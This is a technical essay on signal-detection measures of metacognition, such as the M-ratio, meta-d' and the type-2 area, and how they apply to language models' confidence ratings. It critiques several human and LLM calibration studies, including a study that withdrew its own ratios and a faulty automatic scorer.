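The case for the M-ratio depends on it measuring confidence alone. Barrett and colleagues stated that a good measure should depend on the information available for the confidence judgement, not on where the observer sets the criteria. Meta-d' fully meets this requirement if the standard signal detection model is true, and it came close in most of their simulations of observers that don't fit the model.

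*Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner, 2023) later covered a wider range of observers by simulating data from seven models of how people form confidence. The models differ, for example, in whether confidence uses the same evidence as the answer or a fresh sample of it. Only one kind of model kept the M-ratio independent of both d' and the criteria. In that kind, confidence rests on a separate sample of evidence that can never contradict the answer. In the others, the M-ratio changed with task performance or the criteria under at least some settings, by amounts from negligible to very large. A difference in M-ratio between two conditions is therefore weaker evidence about confidence than it seems, unless one knows how the confidence was formed.

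Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, compared a simulation with a large body of human data. His simulated observer computes the probability that its answer is right and reports it with random noise. When he kept the noise constant and made the task easier, the M-ratio rose steeply from near zero, levelled off at a d' of about 2 (around 80% correct) and then declined slightly. It starts low because on a nearly impossible task every answer has close to a 50% chance of being right, so a little noise hides the differences between them. The M-ratio stayed at 1 for an observer with no noise and at zero for one that rated its confidence at random.

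Guggenmos took the human data from the Confidence Database, a shared collection of experiments that then held 145 datasets. His analyses covered 6,912 people. Because the M-ratio is calculated from d', an error in d' would create a false correlation between the two. He avoided this by calculating d' from one half of each person's trials and the M-ratio from the other half. The M-ratio fell by 0.08 (standard error 0.03) for each one-unit increase in d'. Since a typical M-ratio in the database was about 0.8, he calls the dependence relatively subtle, but he warns that it can produce false results in very large samples.

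The results also depended on how Guggenmos estimated the M-ratio. Taking its logarithm removed the linear trend, although a weak negative rank correlation remained when he pooled all subjects. The hierarchical method, which is attractive when each subject gives few answers, steepened the trend to 0.19 per unit. Subtracting d' from meta-d' instead of dividing by it also did badly, and he advises against using the difference at all.

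Nobody has shown that the same slope holds for language models, and the nine results above show no sign of it. If it did hold, GPT-5's M-ratio on missing words would be about 0.13 too low relative to DeepSeek's, because its d' is 1.6 higher. Correcting for this would roughly double GPT-5's M-ratio lead, which is now 0.12. Guggenmos also points out that the relation might be partly real. People who are good at a task could be better or worse at judging their answers, and correcting for d' would then remove a real difference that the measure should include.

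### How the M-ratio compares with the alternatives

A flaw in the M-ratio is a reason to abandon it only if another measure does better. Rahnev tested all 17 of his measures in the same way, using six large datasets of people making two-choice perceptual decisions. To check that the measures fall when confidence tracks correctness less closely, he altered a few percent of the trials, lowering the confidence rating by one step for right answers and raising it by one step for wrong ones. Every measure fell. In one dataset, average meta-d' dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of the trials and to 0.72 when he altered 6%.

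He then compared easy and hard versions of a task in three datasets, with 20, 466 and 484 people. Separately, he recoded people's ratings to make them look more or less confident overall. The table shows the average effects for some of the measures as Cohen's d, the difference in means in standard deviations. An ideal measure would show zero effect in both columns.

| Measure | Effect of an easier task | Effect of higher overall confidence |
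|---|---|---|
| Type-2 area | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Meta-d' | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Observed area / expected area | −0.39 | 0.09 |
| Observed gamma / expected gamma | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Meta-noise comes from a model in which random shifts of the confidence criteria spoil the ratings without affecting the answers.

The sensitivity measures rise sharply when the task gets easier, and the M-ratio removes most of this effect. It overcorrects a little, which matches Guggenmos's result. It still rises when people give higher confidence ratings. Rahnev found no clear effect of response bias on any measure, but that experiment had only ten participants, and he calls the result preliminary.

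Reliability is a bigger weakness. Rahnev had data from 70 people who did the same task on six days. With 400 trials a day, the agreement between a person's M-ratios on different days was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 for d'. With 100 trials a day, the M-ratio figure was 0.23. Agreement between odd and even trials within a single session was much higher, above 0.83 for every measure with 100 trials.

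Guggenmos had also split sessions and found that the M-ratio's reliability was 0.6 or less with fewer than 400 trials. Rahnev attributes this to the mixture of conditions in many of the datasets that Guggenmos pooled. The way people were asked may also matter. In Guggenmos's data, the average reliability was 0.83 when people gave the answer and the confidence rating together and 0.51 when they gave them one after the other.

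A language model with fixed weights does not change between sessions, so agreement between sessions matters less than it does for people. Researchers can instead calculate agreement between two random halves of a benchmark, much like the odd-and-even test. Difficulty probably affects this agreement, as it does for people. In Guggenmos's simulations, the M-ratio was far more reliable at 80% correct than at 60%, where even 400 to 600 trials gave an agreement of only about 0.4.

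Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as a good default. Only meta-noise and the ratios based on gamma and on a simple correlation did about as well overall, and none clearly beat it. He advises researchers to report more than one measure and to use tasks with a d' above 1, because dividing by a small d' makes the ratio unstable. If performance or overall confidence differs between the conditions, he also advises checking the result with a model-based measure such as meta-noise. He expects model-based measures to replace the M-ratio eventually. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* describes another such measure, whose noise parameter, unlike the conventional scores, did not depend on performance.

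This defence is convincing when models differ greatly in performance. The M-ratio will mislead someone comparing models with d' values of 1.3 and 2.8 far less than the raw area will. The defence is much weaker for small differences in M-ratio. A gap of 0.05 between two models could easily come from a difference in d' or in their general level of confidence, however many questions they answered.

### When some questions are harder than others

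In Rahnev's comparison, task difficulty varied between conditions. Difficulty can also vary within a single test, which causes a different problem that dividing by d' does not fix.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy two-choice questions with a d' of 3 and 1,000 hard ones with a d' of 1. It gets 933 of the easy questions and 691 of the hard ones right. It gives high confidence to every easy question and low confidence to every hard one. Within each set, its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, because every answer has the same rating. But in the combined test, 933 of the 1,624 right answers have high confidence and so do only 67 of the 376 wrong ones, which gives a type-2 area of 0.70.

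The M-ratio looks even better, at 0.97, because the overall accuracy of 81% corresponds to a d' of 1.77 and the confidence ratings fit a meta-d' of about 1.72. By that standard the model is almost an ideal observer, although its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from errors among questions of equal difficulty. Information measures have the same weakness. The model's meta-I is 0.074 bits, higher than the film-review model's 0.047 bits.

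The M-ratio is misleading here because the combined evidence for each kind of item is a mixture of strong and weak evidence, not a single normal curve. An observer who knows which evidence is strong and which is weak can do better than the standard calculation allows. If the model's confidence also used the evidence within each set, the area under its ROC curve would be about 0.80, above the 0.77 that the standard calculation gives as the maximum for a d' of 1.77.

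Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, found this inflation in real data. They reanalysed an experiment in which people judged which of two displays contained a patch with higher contrast. A staircase procedure adjusted the contrast throughout to keep everyone at about 71% correct. For each of 31 people, they compared three sets of trials: those at the person's most frequent contrast, those at that contrast and its two neighbours, and all 500 trials.

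d' was about the same in the three sets, but the measures of confidence rose as the range of contrasts widened. The type-2 area increased by 0.034, meta-d' by 0.24 and the M-ratio by 0.18 from a single contrast to the full range. The increases remained when the researchers matched the number of trials, and they were larger for people who had seen more varied contrasts. The increase in the M-ratio is about as large as the differences between models that Servajean and Servajean found significant.

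The scores probably rose mainly because right answers were easier to tell from wrong ones. Noise that affects the rating but not the answer may have raised the M-ratio (meta-d'/d') further. Varying the contrast acts like extra noise in the evidence, and when the ratings are already noisy, this lowers d' more than meta-d'. In a published correction, Rahnev and Fleming say that this second mechanism probably raised the efficiency scores but not the sensitivity scores, such as the area under the curve.

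Psychologists can limit the problem by showing everyone stimuli of one difficulty, but performance can then differ between people. Using a staircase instead equalises performance but mixes difficulties. Guggenmos, who describes this dilemma, sees no general solution. He recommends measuring whichever remains, the differences in performance or the mixture of difficulties, and allowing for it in the analysis.

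Benchmarks for language models usually don't try to hold difficulty constant. A general knowledge test may include both a question about a capital city and one about an obscure treaty, and a model can score well on measures of how confidence tracks correctness by being less sure about obscure subjects. Even the sentences in Servajean and Servajean's tasks must have varied in difficulty, since a review that calls a film "wonderful" is easier to classify than a sarcastic one. Rahnev and Fleming make the same point about photographs of faces, some of which are easier to recognise than others whatever the researcher does.

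Variation in difficulty between questions can't be removed completely when testing a language model. A person may see the same faint pattern twice and answer differently because perception is noisy, but a model that always picks its most probable answer will normally repeat itself, so its errors come from differences between the questions. If difficulty meant the model's own chance of getting a question right, every question would be either perfectly easy or impossible. Questions of equal difficulty would then be answered all correctly or all incorrectly, leaving no difference for confidence to track. Difficulty therefore has to be measured another way, such as by the share of other models that get the question wrong or the length of the calculation it requires.

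With such a scale, a researcher can sort the questions into bands, calculate the type-2 area within each, and average the areas, weighting each by the number of pairs of right and wrong answers in its band. In the example with easy and hard questions, 55% of all such pairs combine an easy question with a hard one, and these pairs raise the area to 0.70. Comparing answers only within a band removes them, and the area drops to 0.50. Rahnev and Fleming recommend a similar approach for people, with a separate estimate at each difficulty that the researcher may then average. Splitting the questions makes the estimates less precise, since the easy bands contain few errors and an M-ratio fitted to so few would be unreliable.

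The pooled score is still meaningful, because a user who sends a model questions of every kind benefits from knowing which ones are hard. But another system, or a person who had read only the question, might have known that too. If the pooled score is high but the score within the bands is near chance, the model's confidence mostly reflects the difficulty of the question. If the model also does well within the bands, its confidence contains information about the particular answer it gave.

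### A test at equal performance

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations for GPT-5's lead on missing words. Researchers could give both models several versions of the same sentences, for example with one, two or three words deleted. They would record confidence on a scale with more than five levels and find the version on which DeepSeek matches GPT-5's current d' of 2.84.

If DeepSeek's M-ratio stays at 0.71 on the easier version, its meta-d' there should be about 2.0 and its type-2 area about 0.80. On the same continuous scale, GPT-5's present results correspond to an area of 0.84. The gap between the models would shrink from 0.20 to 0.04, which would mean that most of GPT-5's present lead in area comes from its better performance on the task. If DeepSeek's area stayed well below 0.80, its M-ratio on the harder version would have overstated how well its confidence tracks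 its correctness. Repeating the comparison within bands of equally difficult sentences would show how much of either model's score depends on recognising which sentences are hard.

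## Whether meta-d' can be used on multiple-choice and open-ended questions

Servajean and Servajean could calculate d' because each of their tasks had two possible answers. Most benchmarks don't have this format. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, gives four options, and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, gives none. Researchers can still calculate the type-2 area for either test. The M-ratio, however, requires knowing how often the model answered "B" on B items and how often it answered "B" on A items, and a question such as "Who painted *Guernica*?" is neither an A item nor a B item.

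Researchers have dealt with this by either relabelling the answers they already have or rewriting the questions so that each has two options. Relabelling is much less work, but the resulting ratio can't be used to measure efficiency.

### Treating correctness as the stimulus

Relabelling treats the model's correct answers as the B items and its wrong answers as the A items. The researcher then splits the confidence scale at some point. Confidence above the split counts as the response "B" and confidence below it as "A", while the distance from the split counts as confidence in that response. An eight-level scale split in the middle becomes two responses with four confidence levels each, and the usual software will fit the resulting table.

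The d' of this table is

d' = z(share of correct answers above the split) − z(share of wrong answers above the split)

This is the type-2 d' from the discussion of ideal observers, calculated at one cut through the confidence ratings. It depends only on how confident the model was when right and when wrong, not on which answers it chose. Meta-d' then comes from the other cuts through the same ratings. The numerator and denominator of the ratio therefore both measure metacognitive sensitivity rather than performance on the type-1 task.

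Suppose confidence in wrong answers follows a normal curve with a mean of 0, and confidence in correct answers follows one with a mean of D, both with a standard deviation of 1. The split gives a d' of D. Meta-d' is the distance between two normal curves that would reproduce the remaining ratings. Those ratings come from cutting the same two curves, so meta-d' is also D, and the ratio of meta-d' to d' is 1. The ratio is 1 both when D is 0.1, where the type-2 area is 0.53 and confidence is almost useless, and when D is 3, where the area is 0.98.

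The relabelled ratio can differ from 1 only by chance or because the two confidence distributions aren't normal curves with equal spread. When it does differ, its value can be arbitrary. For the film reviews, the proper M-ratio, calculated from the model's "A" and "B" answers, is 0.71, but relabelling the same 2,000 answers gives two other values, depending on where the researcher splits the scale.

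| Split | Relabelled d' | Relabelled meta-d' | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between low and medium | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| Between medium and high | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Someone would conclude from the first split that the model was well above the ideal, and from the second that it was well below. The 0.74 comes from comparing one part of the confidence curve with another, so it is close to the proper value only by coincidence.

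### A study that withdrew its own ratios

Cacioli published M-ratios of this kind and later retracted them. In the study, four open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, another short-answer set. They answered every question at seven sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's choice of words is, for a total of 224,000 answers. Confidence was the length-normalised log-probability of the answer, sorted into eight levels.

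The first version reported M-ratios from 0.85 to 1.05 and claimed that they ranked the models in the opposite order to the type-2 area. Cacioli argued that the area mixes knowledge with self-monitoring, and that the ratio separates them. The second version replaced the ratio with Dayan's normalised information measure, meta-I2r. The table combines figures from both versions for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.0. All these figures depend on the original marking of the answers, which later turned out to be faulty.

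| Model | Accuracy | d' in version 1 | M-ratio in version 1 | Type-2 area | z-ROC slope | Meta-I2r in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.427 | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.855 | 0.81 | 0.328 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.428 | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.839 | 1.18 | 0.292 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.543 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.831 | 0.86 | 0.276 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.600 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.747 | 0.99 | 0.143 |

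The d' column is the type-2 area in other units. For two normal curves with equal spread, the area is Φ(d'/√2), which turns the four values of d' into areas of 0.87, 0.84, 0.84 and 0.75, almost the same as the measured ones. If d' measured how well the models answer trivia questions, Gemma should have had the highest value and Mistral one of the lowest, but the order is the reverse. Dividing by this d' therefore divided each model's metacognitive sensitivity by another estimate of the same thing, which didn't remove the effect of knowledge.

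In the second version, Cacioli explained that the ratio was "pinned near 1 by construction" and reflected only departures from equal spread. As evidence, he reported that the old ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the z-ROC slopes, the highest value possible when two of the four ratios are tied. Four models would be weak evidence on their own, but the mathematical argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on which models are tested.

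The claim that the rankings were opposite was also too strong, at least by the areas in the table. Mistral has the largest area and the lowest ratio, but Llama-3-Base has both a larger area and a higher ratio than Llama-3-Instruct.

Several of the usual safeguards didn't reveal the mistake. Cacioli had registered the analysis in advance for three of the models, which stops a researcher from choosing a measure after seeing the results but doesn't ensure that the measure is suitable. He had also repeated the calculation with three and six confidence levels on each side of the split instead of four, and no ratio changed by more than 0.048. But if the arithmetic keeps a ratio near 1, the ratio will be stable whether or not it measures anything useful.

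The replacement measure also changed the conclusions about individual subjects. Geography was Gemma's best subject by the M-ratio, at 1.51, but its worst by meta-I2r, at 0.065. Someone who used the first version to decide where to trust Gemma's confidence would therefore have chosen the subject where it was least informative. Arts and literature was Mistral's worst subject by the M-ratio and its best by meta-I2r. The second version describes the finding that results vary by subject as unchanged, which is true only in that they vary under both measures.

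### The link with accuracy

By the figures in the second version, less accurate models had more informative confidence, and the rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I2r on TriviaQA was −1. Cacioli wrote that the same order held on Natural Questions, but the two Llama models swapped places there, with 0.192 for Llama-3-Instruct and 0.140 for Llama-3-Base.

A stronger model's confidence could look less informative than a weaker model's simply because its errors are harder to detect. A weak model makes many obvious mistakes, which tend to have low confidence and are easy to tell from its correct answers. A stronger model gets those questions right, so its remaining errors are mostly near misses on which high confidence was reasonable. Cacioli did not conclude that knowledge makes models worse at judging themselves.

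Dividing by the entropy of correctness can't correct for that, because the entropy depends only on the error rate, not on how hard the errors are to spot. Here, meta-I2r also ranked the four models in the same order as the type-2 area did. All four accuracies were fairly close to 50%, where the entropy is nearly flat, so the divisor varied only between 0.971 and 0.995 bits.

In the third version, Cacioli reported a more basic problem: the automatic scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After he corrected the marking, the inverse link with accuracy disappeared. Meta-I2r still ranked the models exactly as the simpler AUROC did, so it added nothing to the comparison between models on these data.

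### How a scorer can create a result

The scorer accepted an answer if it exactly matched one of the accepted forms. Otherwise it compared the answer with the accepted forms using a standard Python function and accepted a similarity of at least 0.85. The function doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the total length of both strings. If the accepted form is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", 8 characters match out of a total of 44, so the similarity is 16 / 44 = 0.36. Taken literally, the rule marks this correct answer wrong. It would also accept "Queen Elizabeth I" when the correct answer is "Queen Elizabeth II", or the reverse, because their similarity is 0.97.

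A rule like this penalises models that answer in full sentences. Marking their correct answers wrong lowers the measured accuracy and, as with a faulty answer key, the type-2 area. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and has a true type-2 area of 0.85, and the scorer's misses are unrelated to confidence.

| Correct answers missed | Measured accuracy | "Wrong" answers that are really correct | Measured area |
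|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% | 0.85 |
| 26% | 44% | 28% | 0.75 |
| 53% | 28% | 44% | 0.69 |

Misses could also raise the area if they are related to confidence. If a model's wordy answers have lower log-probabilities than its short ones, and the scorer wrongly rejects the wordy ones, low confidence will predict rejection. The area would then partly measure how well confidence predicts the format of the answer. This is a particular risk when confidence comes from token probabilities, because the same words determine both the confidence and the mark.

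Larger samples don't reduce the scoring error, because it is the same in every batch. The permutation tests and bootstrap intervals in Cacioli's second version measured only random error, and the replication on Natural Questions used the same scorer. A better check would be to mark a few hundred answers from each model by hand, including plenty that the scorer rejected. Each model needs its own check because a scorer that is equally inaccurate on all models distorts a comparison less than one that fails mainly on one model's style.

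### Other calculations under the same name

*Rescaling Confidence* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tests whether the scale on which a model states its confidence affects how informative that confidence is. It reports M-ratios for six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. MMLU has four options per question, TruthfulQA is a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K requires a numerical answer, so none of them is set up as a two-choice signal detection task.

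Their description of d' is the model's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers. For meta-d', they call any confidence above a threshold of 0.9 or 0.95 high and print the formula

meta-d' = z(H₂) − z(F₂)

H₂ and F₂ are again the shares of correct and wrong answers with high confidence, so the formula gives type-2 d', whose value depends on the cutoff for high confidence. Dai and Wang cite Maniscalco and Lau's method and mention mapping the criteria onto the meta-d' scale, but the printed formula doesn't include that step. They describe their public repository as holding the paper, its source files, the figures and citation data, so it doesn't show which calculation they ran.

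Dividing each published meta-d' by its M-ratio gives the d' used to calculate that ratio. This d' stays between 1.87 and 2.07 across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, although accuracy ranges from 58% to 85%. On a four-option test with normally distributed evidence, those two accuracies would correspond to d' values of about 1.1 and 2.1. The d' used therefore doesn't seem to measure type-1 performance, and the M-ratio is roughly half the reported meta-d'.

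The areas also fit the printed formula better than they fit the standard meta-d'. GPT-5.2 has an average meta-d' of 1.84 and an average area of 0.88. An unbiased ideal observer with a d' of 1.84 would have an area of about 0.78, even on a continuous confidence scale. Two normal confidence curves 1.84 standard deviations apart would give 0.90, and ties could explain the small difference. The comparison is approximate because the figures are averages over three benchmarks, but the mismatch with the standard measure is large.

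The experiments are still useful for comparing how well a model's high ratings separate right answers from wrong ones on two confidence scales. But changing the scale can change which ratings pass the threshold as well as how the model behaves. On a scale from 0 to 5, only a 5 is above 0.9 of the maximum, while on a scale from 0 to 100 every rating from 91 to 100 is. A full ROC curve for each scale would separate the two effects.

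### Rewriting the options as pairs

Multiple-choice questions can be converted to the two-alternative form that meta-d' needs. In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues paired the correct option with each wrong one and presented each pair in both orders, so a question with four options became six questions with two. The correct answer was "A" in one order and "B" in the other.

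Their method then has four steps.

1. Ask the model for an answer and a confidence value, sort the values into levels, and count the answers for each combination of correct option, chosen option and confidence level.
2. Calculate d' and the criterion from the answers alone, with the ordinary formulas.
3. Fit a second signal detection model to the shares of answers at each confidence level. Keep the type-1 criterion fixed and adjust the d' and the confidence criteria to make the squared differences between the observed and predicted shares as small as possible. During the fit, accuracy must rise with every step in confidence.
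4. Divide the d' from the second model by the d' from the answers.

The result is essentially an M-ratio. Wang and colleagues describe the third step as finding the cognitive ability that would be required if metacognition were optimal, which is the idea behind meta-d'. Their rule that accuracy must rise with confidence adds almost nothing, because that is always true in a model with two normal curves of equal spread when d' is above zero. More importantly, they fix the criterion itself, while Maniscalco and Lau fix its position relative to d'. The two versions agree if the language model has no preference for the first or second option. Swapping the order of the options doesn't remove such a preference, so a language model that favours the first option can get a different score from each version.

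The researchers tested three models, now old, on eight datasets ranging from school maths to medicine and business ethics. The table shows the average ratios for three of the ways they obtained confidence.

| Source of confidence | LLaMA2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Stated for several candidate answers | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

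The ratio depended as much on the source of the confidence as on the model. GPT-4 had a higher ratio than LLaMA2 for every source in the table, but the ratio for GPT-4's directly stated confidence was lower than the ratio for LLaMA2's agreement among samples. For GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step before stating confidence raised the ratio only to 0.38.

Wang and colleagues argue that the method separates metacognition from knowledge, since its results hardly changed between datasets. For GPT-3.5, the standard deviation of the ratio across the eight datasets was less than 1% of its average for every source of confidence. With directly stated confidence, for example, all eight ratios were between 0.319 and 0.328.

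Those ratios are closer together than sampling error should allow. The film-review ratio, based on 2,000 answers, is uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction. Judging from that, it would take several hundred thousand answers per dataset to reduce random variation to the standard deviation of about 0.003 that Wang and colleagues found, far more than these exam collections contain. The calculation is rough because the uncertainty depends on the task and the fit, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for sampling error to allow such close ratios.

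The comparison with the type-2 area also has a problem. For directly stated confidence, the standard deviation of the area across datasets was reportedly 73% of its average. Since an area can't exceed 1, this would require some areas below about 0.3, meaning that on those datasets GPT-3.5 was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. But Xiong and colleagues generally found areas near or somewhat above chance for models of that period. Also, a score that stays the same on every dataset need not measure metacognitive efficiency, since a number unrelated to confidence could be just as stable, and a model's real efficiency might well differ between mathematics and ethics.

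Wang and colleagues also compared the ratios with performance on AbstainQA, in which a model should decline questions it can't answer correctly. The ratios and AbstainQA performance showed similar trends across the nine combinations of model and confidence source in the table. However, more capable models could do better on both for other reasons, and nine results from three models aren't enough to rule that out.

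### What pairing changes

The pairs give the M-ratio a valid type-1 task, but one that is different from the original and easier. A model that gets 80% of four-option questions right would get about 91% of the pairs right, because it has to reject only one wrong option at a time. This assumes that each option produces normally distributed evidence and that all the wrong options are equally tempting. Having fewer errors makes the fit less precise for a given number of answers.

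The wrong options in real multiple-choice questions are rarely equally tempting. A question about Australia's capital might offer Canberra, Sydney, Paris and Lima, where Canberra is easier to tell from Lima than from Sydney. This variation in difficulty within a single question can inflate the M-ratio, as can the mixture of easy and hard questions described earlier.

The six versions of a question are also closely related, so a bootstrap should resample them as a group. A model's confidence when it sees only Canberra and Sydney may differ from its confidence when it sees all four options, so a high ratio on pairs doesn't guarantee useful confidence on the original test.

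### Lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions cause a problem for the area as well, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess it. Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses the rest at random, and always has high confidence when it knows and low confidence when it guesses. It couldn't be better informed about its own knowledge. But its lucky guesses are correct answers with low confidence, tied with its wrong answers, and each tie counts half. The area is therefore

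area = 1 − ½ × (share of correct answers that are lucky guesses)

| Questions the model knows | Area with two options | Area with four options | Area with no options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The last column assumes that random guesses at open questions are never right. The area rises down the table as the model learns more, although its awareness of what it knows is perfect in every row. Across each row, the same model scores higher when there are more options. We therefore can't directly compare areas between a two-option and a four-option test, or between a weak and a strong model on the same multiple-choice test. The effect of the models' knowledge is small when both know most of the answers.

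Guessing also changes how much information confidence can carry. At 80% accuracy on two-option questions, Meyen and colleagues' maximum for meta-I is 0.322 bits, since the chance of being right never falls below 50%. With four options, it can fall to 25%. The most informative confidence would then be certain about 73% of the answers and guess the other 27% with a one-in-four chance of success. Each guess leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty, so the maximum is

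0.722 − 0.267 × 0.811 = 0.506 bits

On open-ended questions, the chance that an answer is right can fall to almost zero, and the maximum approaches the full 0.722 bits. An observer could then identify every error, so it is reasonable to divide by the entropy of correctness, as Cacioli did. On a four-option test, the same division makes the score look worse than it should.

### An ideal observer for four options

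The logic of meta-d' doesn't have to stop at two alternatives. One can assume that each of the four options produces a separate value of evidence, with a mean of d' for the correct option and 0 for the others, and that the model chooses the highest. Its accuracy is then

P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d') Φ(x)³ dx

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The cube appears because all three wrong options have to fall below the correct one. An accuracy of 80% gives a d' of about 1.9.

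An ideal observer would base its confidence on the probability that the chosen option is correct. If the evidence values are x₁ to x₄ and the observer has chosen the first option, this probability is

exp(d'x₁) / [exp(d'x₁) + exp(d'x₂) + exp(d'x₃) + exp(d'x₄)]

This has the same form as a language model's softmax. A program could simulate the ideal observer at different values of d', find the value that best reproduces the observed confidence ratings, and divide that value by the d' calculated from accuracy, which would again be an independent measure of performance.

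The extra assumptions that the three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen and that their evidence is independent are hard to defend. TruthfulQA is designed to include false answers that many people believe, so a model may be more likely to choose a particular wrong option than the correct one. Fitting a different mean for each option would require much more data, and the options would have to play similar roles in every question. Separate means would not help with open-ended questions, which have no fixed set of options.

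### True-or-false versions and cautious relabelling

A researcher can turn an open-ended question into a two-choice task by supplying a candidate answer. Half the candidates are correct and half are plausible but wrong. The model labels each one "true" or "false" and rates its confidence in that label. The hit rate is the share of correct candidates labeled true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong candidates labeled true, so d', meta-d' and their ratio all have their usual meaning.

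The candidates shouldn't be the model's own earlier answers, as they are in P(True). If they are, d' measures how well the model detects its own errors, which is already its metacognitive sensitivity on the original question, and the M-ratio would describe its confidence in those error judgements. If the candidates come from elsewhere, d' measures how well the model recognises correct answers. Recognising Canberra as Australia's capital is easier than recalling it, and the result depends on how plausible the false candidates are. The evidence may also have a different spread for true statements than for false ones, which can distort the usual fit because it assumes equal spreads.

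A defender of relabelling could reply that all this effort is unnecessary if one drops the ratio. The relabelled table is a perfectly good description of the type-2 ROC, and signal detection theory offers ways to summarise it. Cacioli's second version does this by fitting a straight line to the z-ROC. From the slope, s, and the intercept of that line comes a measure of sensitivity that allows for unequal spreads:

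d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × intercept

Mistral and Llama-3-Base had nearly the same d_a, 1.48 and 1.46, but slopes of 0.81 and 1.18, so which model would keep more of its correct answers depends on how strict the cut is. According to the fitted lines, a strict cut that lets through 5% of the wrong answers would keep about 50% of Mistral's correct answers and about 37% of Llama-3-Base's. A loose cut that lets through half of the wrong answers would keep 91% of Mistral's and 95% of Llama-3-Base's. These percentages depend on the faulty marking, so they illustrate the method and shouldn't guide a choice between the two models. Relabelling can properly provide this kind of result, because the percentages describe how confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not how well it could have separated them.

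## Whether a language model's confidence has the shape the measures assume

Meta-d' assumes that confidence ratings come from dividing a single continuous quantity at fixed thresholds, and that this quantity has the same spread for both kinds of item. AUROC and the information measures assume less, but they also depend on how finely the ratings divide the answers. Language models break these assumptions in several ways, and a violation that invalidates one measure may hardly affect another.

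### A few round numbers

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026; previously titled *Rescaling Confidence*) counted the numbers that six models wrote when asked for their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Most common number | Its share of ratings | Share of the three most common | Distinct numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 92% | 17 |
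| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 78% | 28 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 82% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 89% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 90% | 15 |

A model that knew every answer should always write 100, so clustering alone doesn't make the ratings bad. But Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it rated 100, compared with 78% overall. That implies it was right on about 76% of the rest, so a rating of 100 gave almost no information about whether an answer was correct. About 45% of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer would be tied at 100.

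These figures are hard to reconcile with the type-2 area of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini. The figures imply that about two thirds of its wrong answers had the highest possible rating, which no correct answer can exceed. Even if the other ratings separated right from wrong perfectly, the area couldn't be above about 0.57. This calculation is approximate because the published figures are averages over three benchmarks, but averaging is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

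Clustering is even stronger in small models. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions each. On average, 92% of the ratings were 95 or higher. The areas still ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, because a few low ratings can raise the area a lot. Suppose a model usually gives the top rating, but gives a lower one to 2% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. At 70% accuracy, about 90% of its answers get the top rating, but its area is still (1 + 0.98 − 0.70) / 2 = 0.64.

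That area correctly describes the ratings, but it depends on a single cut. The single cut is a bigger problem for meta-d', because one cut isn't enough to test the assumed curve, as with Mistral's ratings on missing words. An information measure would correctly give a low score, but using finer bins couldn't recover distinctions the model never expressed.

Cacioli also tried replacing the numbers with ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Accuracy fell below 5% in five of the seven models. The prompt told the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without explanation, but they hadn't answered yet, so they probably often wrote only a phrase. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether phrases would spread the ratings out.

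### Changing the scale

Dai and Wang varied the number of steps on the scale, its lower bound and the regularity of its range. They tested scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100 on the six models and on the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All seven had their highest M-ratio on the 0–20 scale, where it was 0.03 to 0.08 higher than on the 0–100 scale. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 0.95 on the 0–20 scale and 0.92 on the 0–100 scale.

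However, this ratio doesn't seem to be the standard M-ratio. Its cutoff for high confidence is 0.9 of the range, so changing the scale also changes which ratings pass. The advantage on MMLU was also identical at each of three temperatures, at 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and 0.07 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Even a real effect would normally vary more between temperatures in a sample of 1,000 questions. The 0–20 scale is worth trying, but these results don't establish its advantage.

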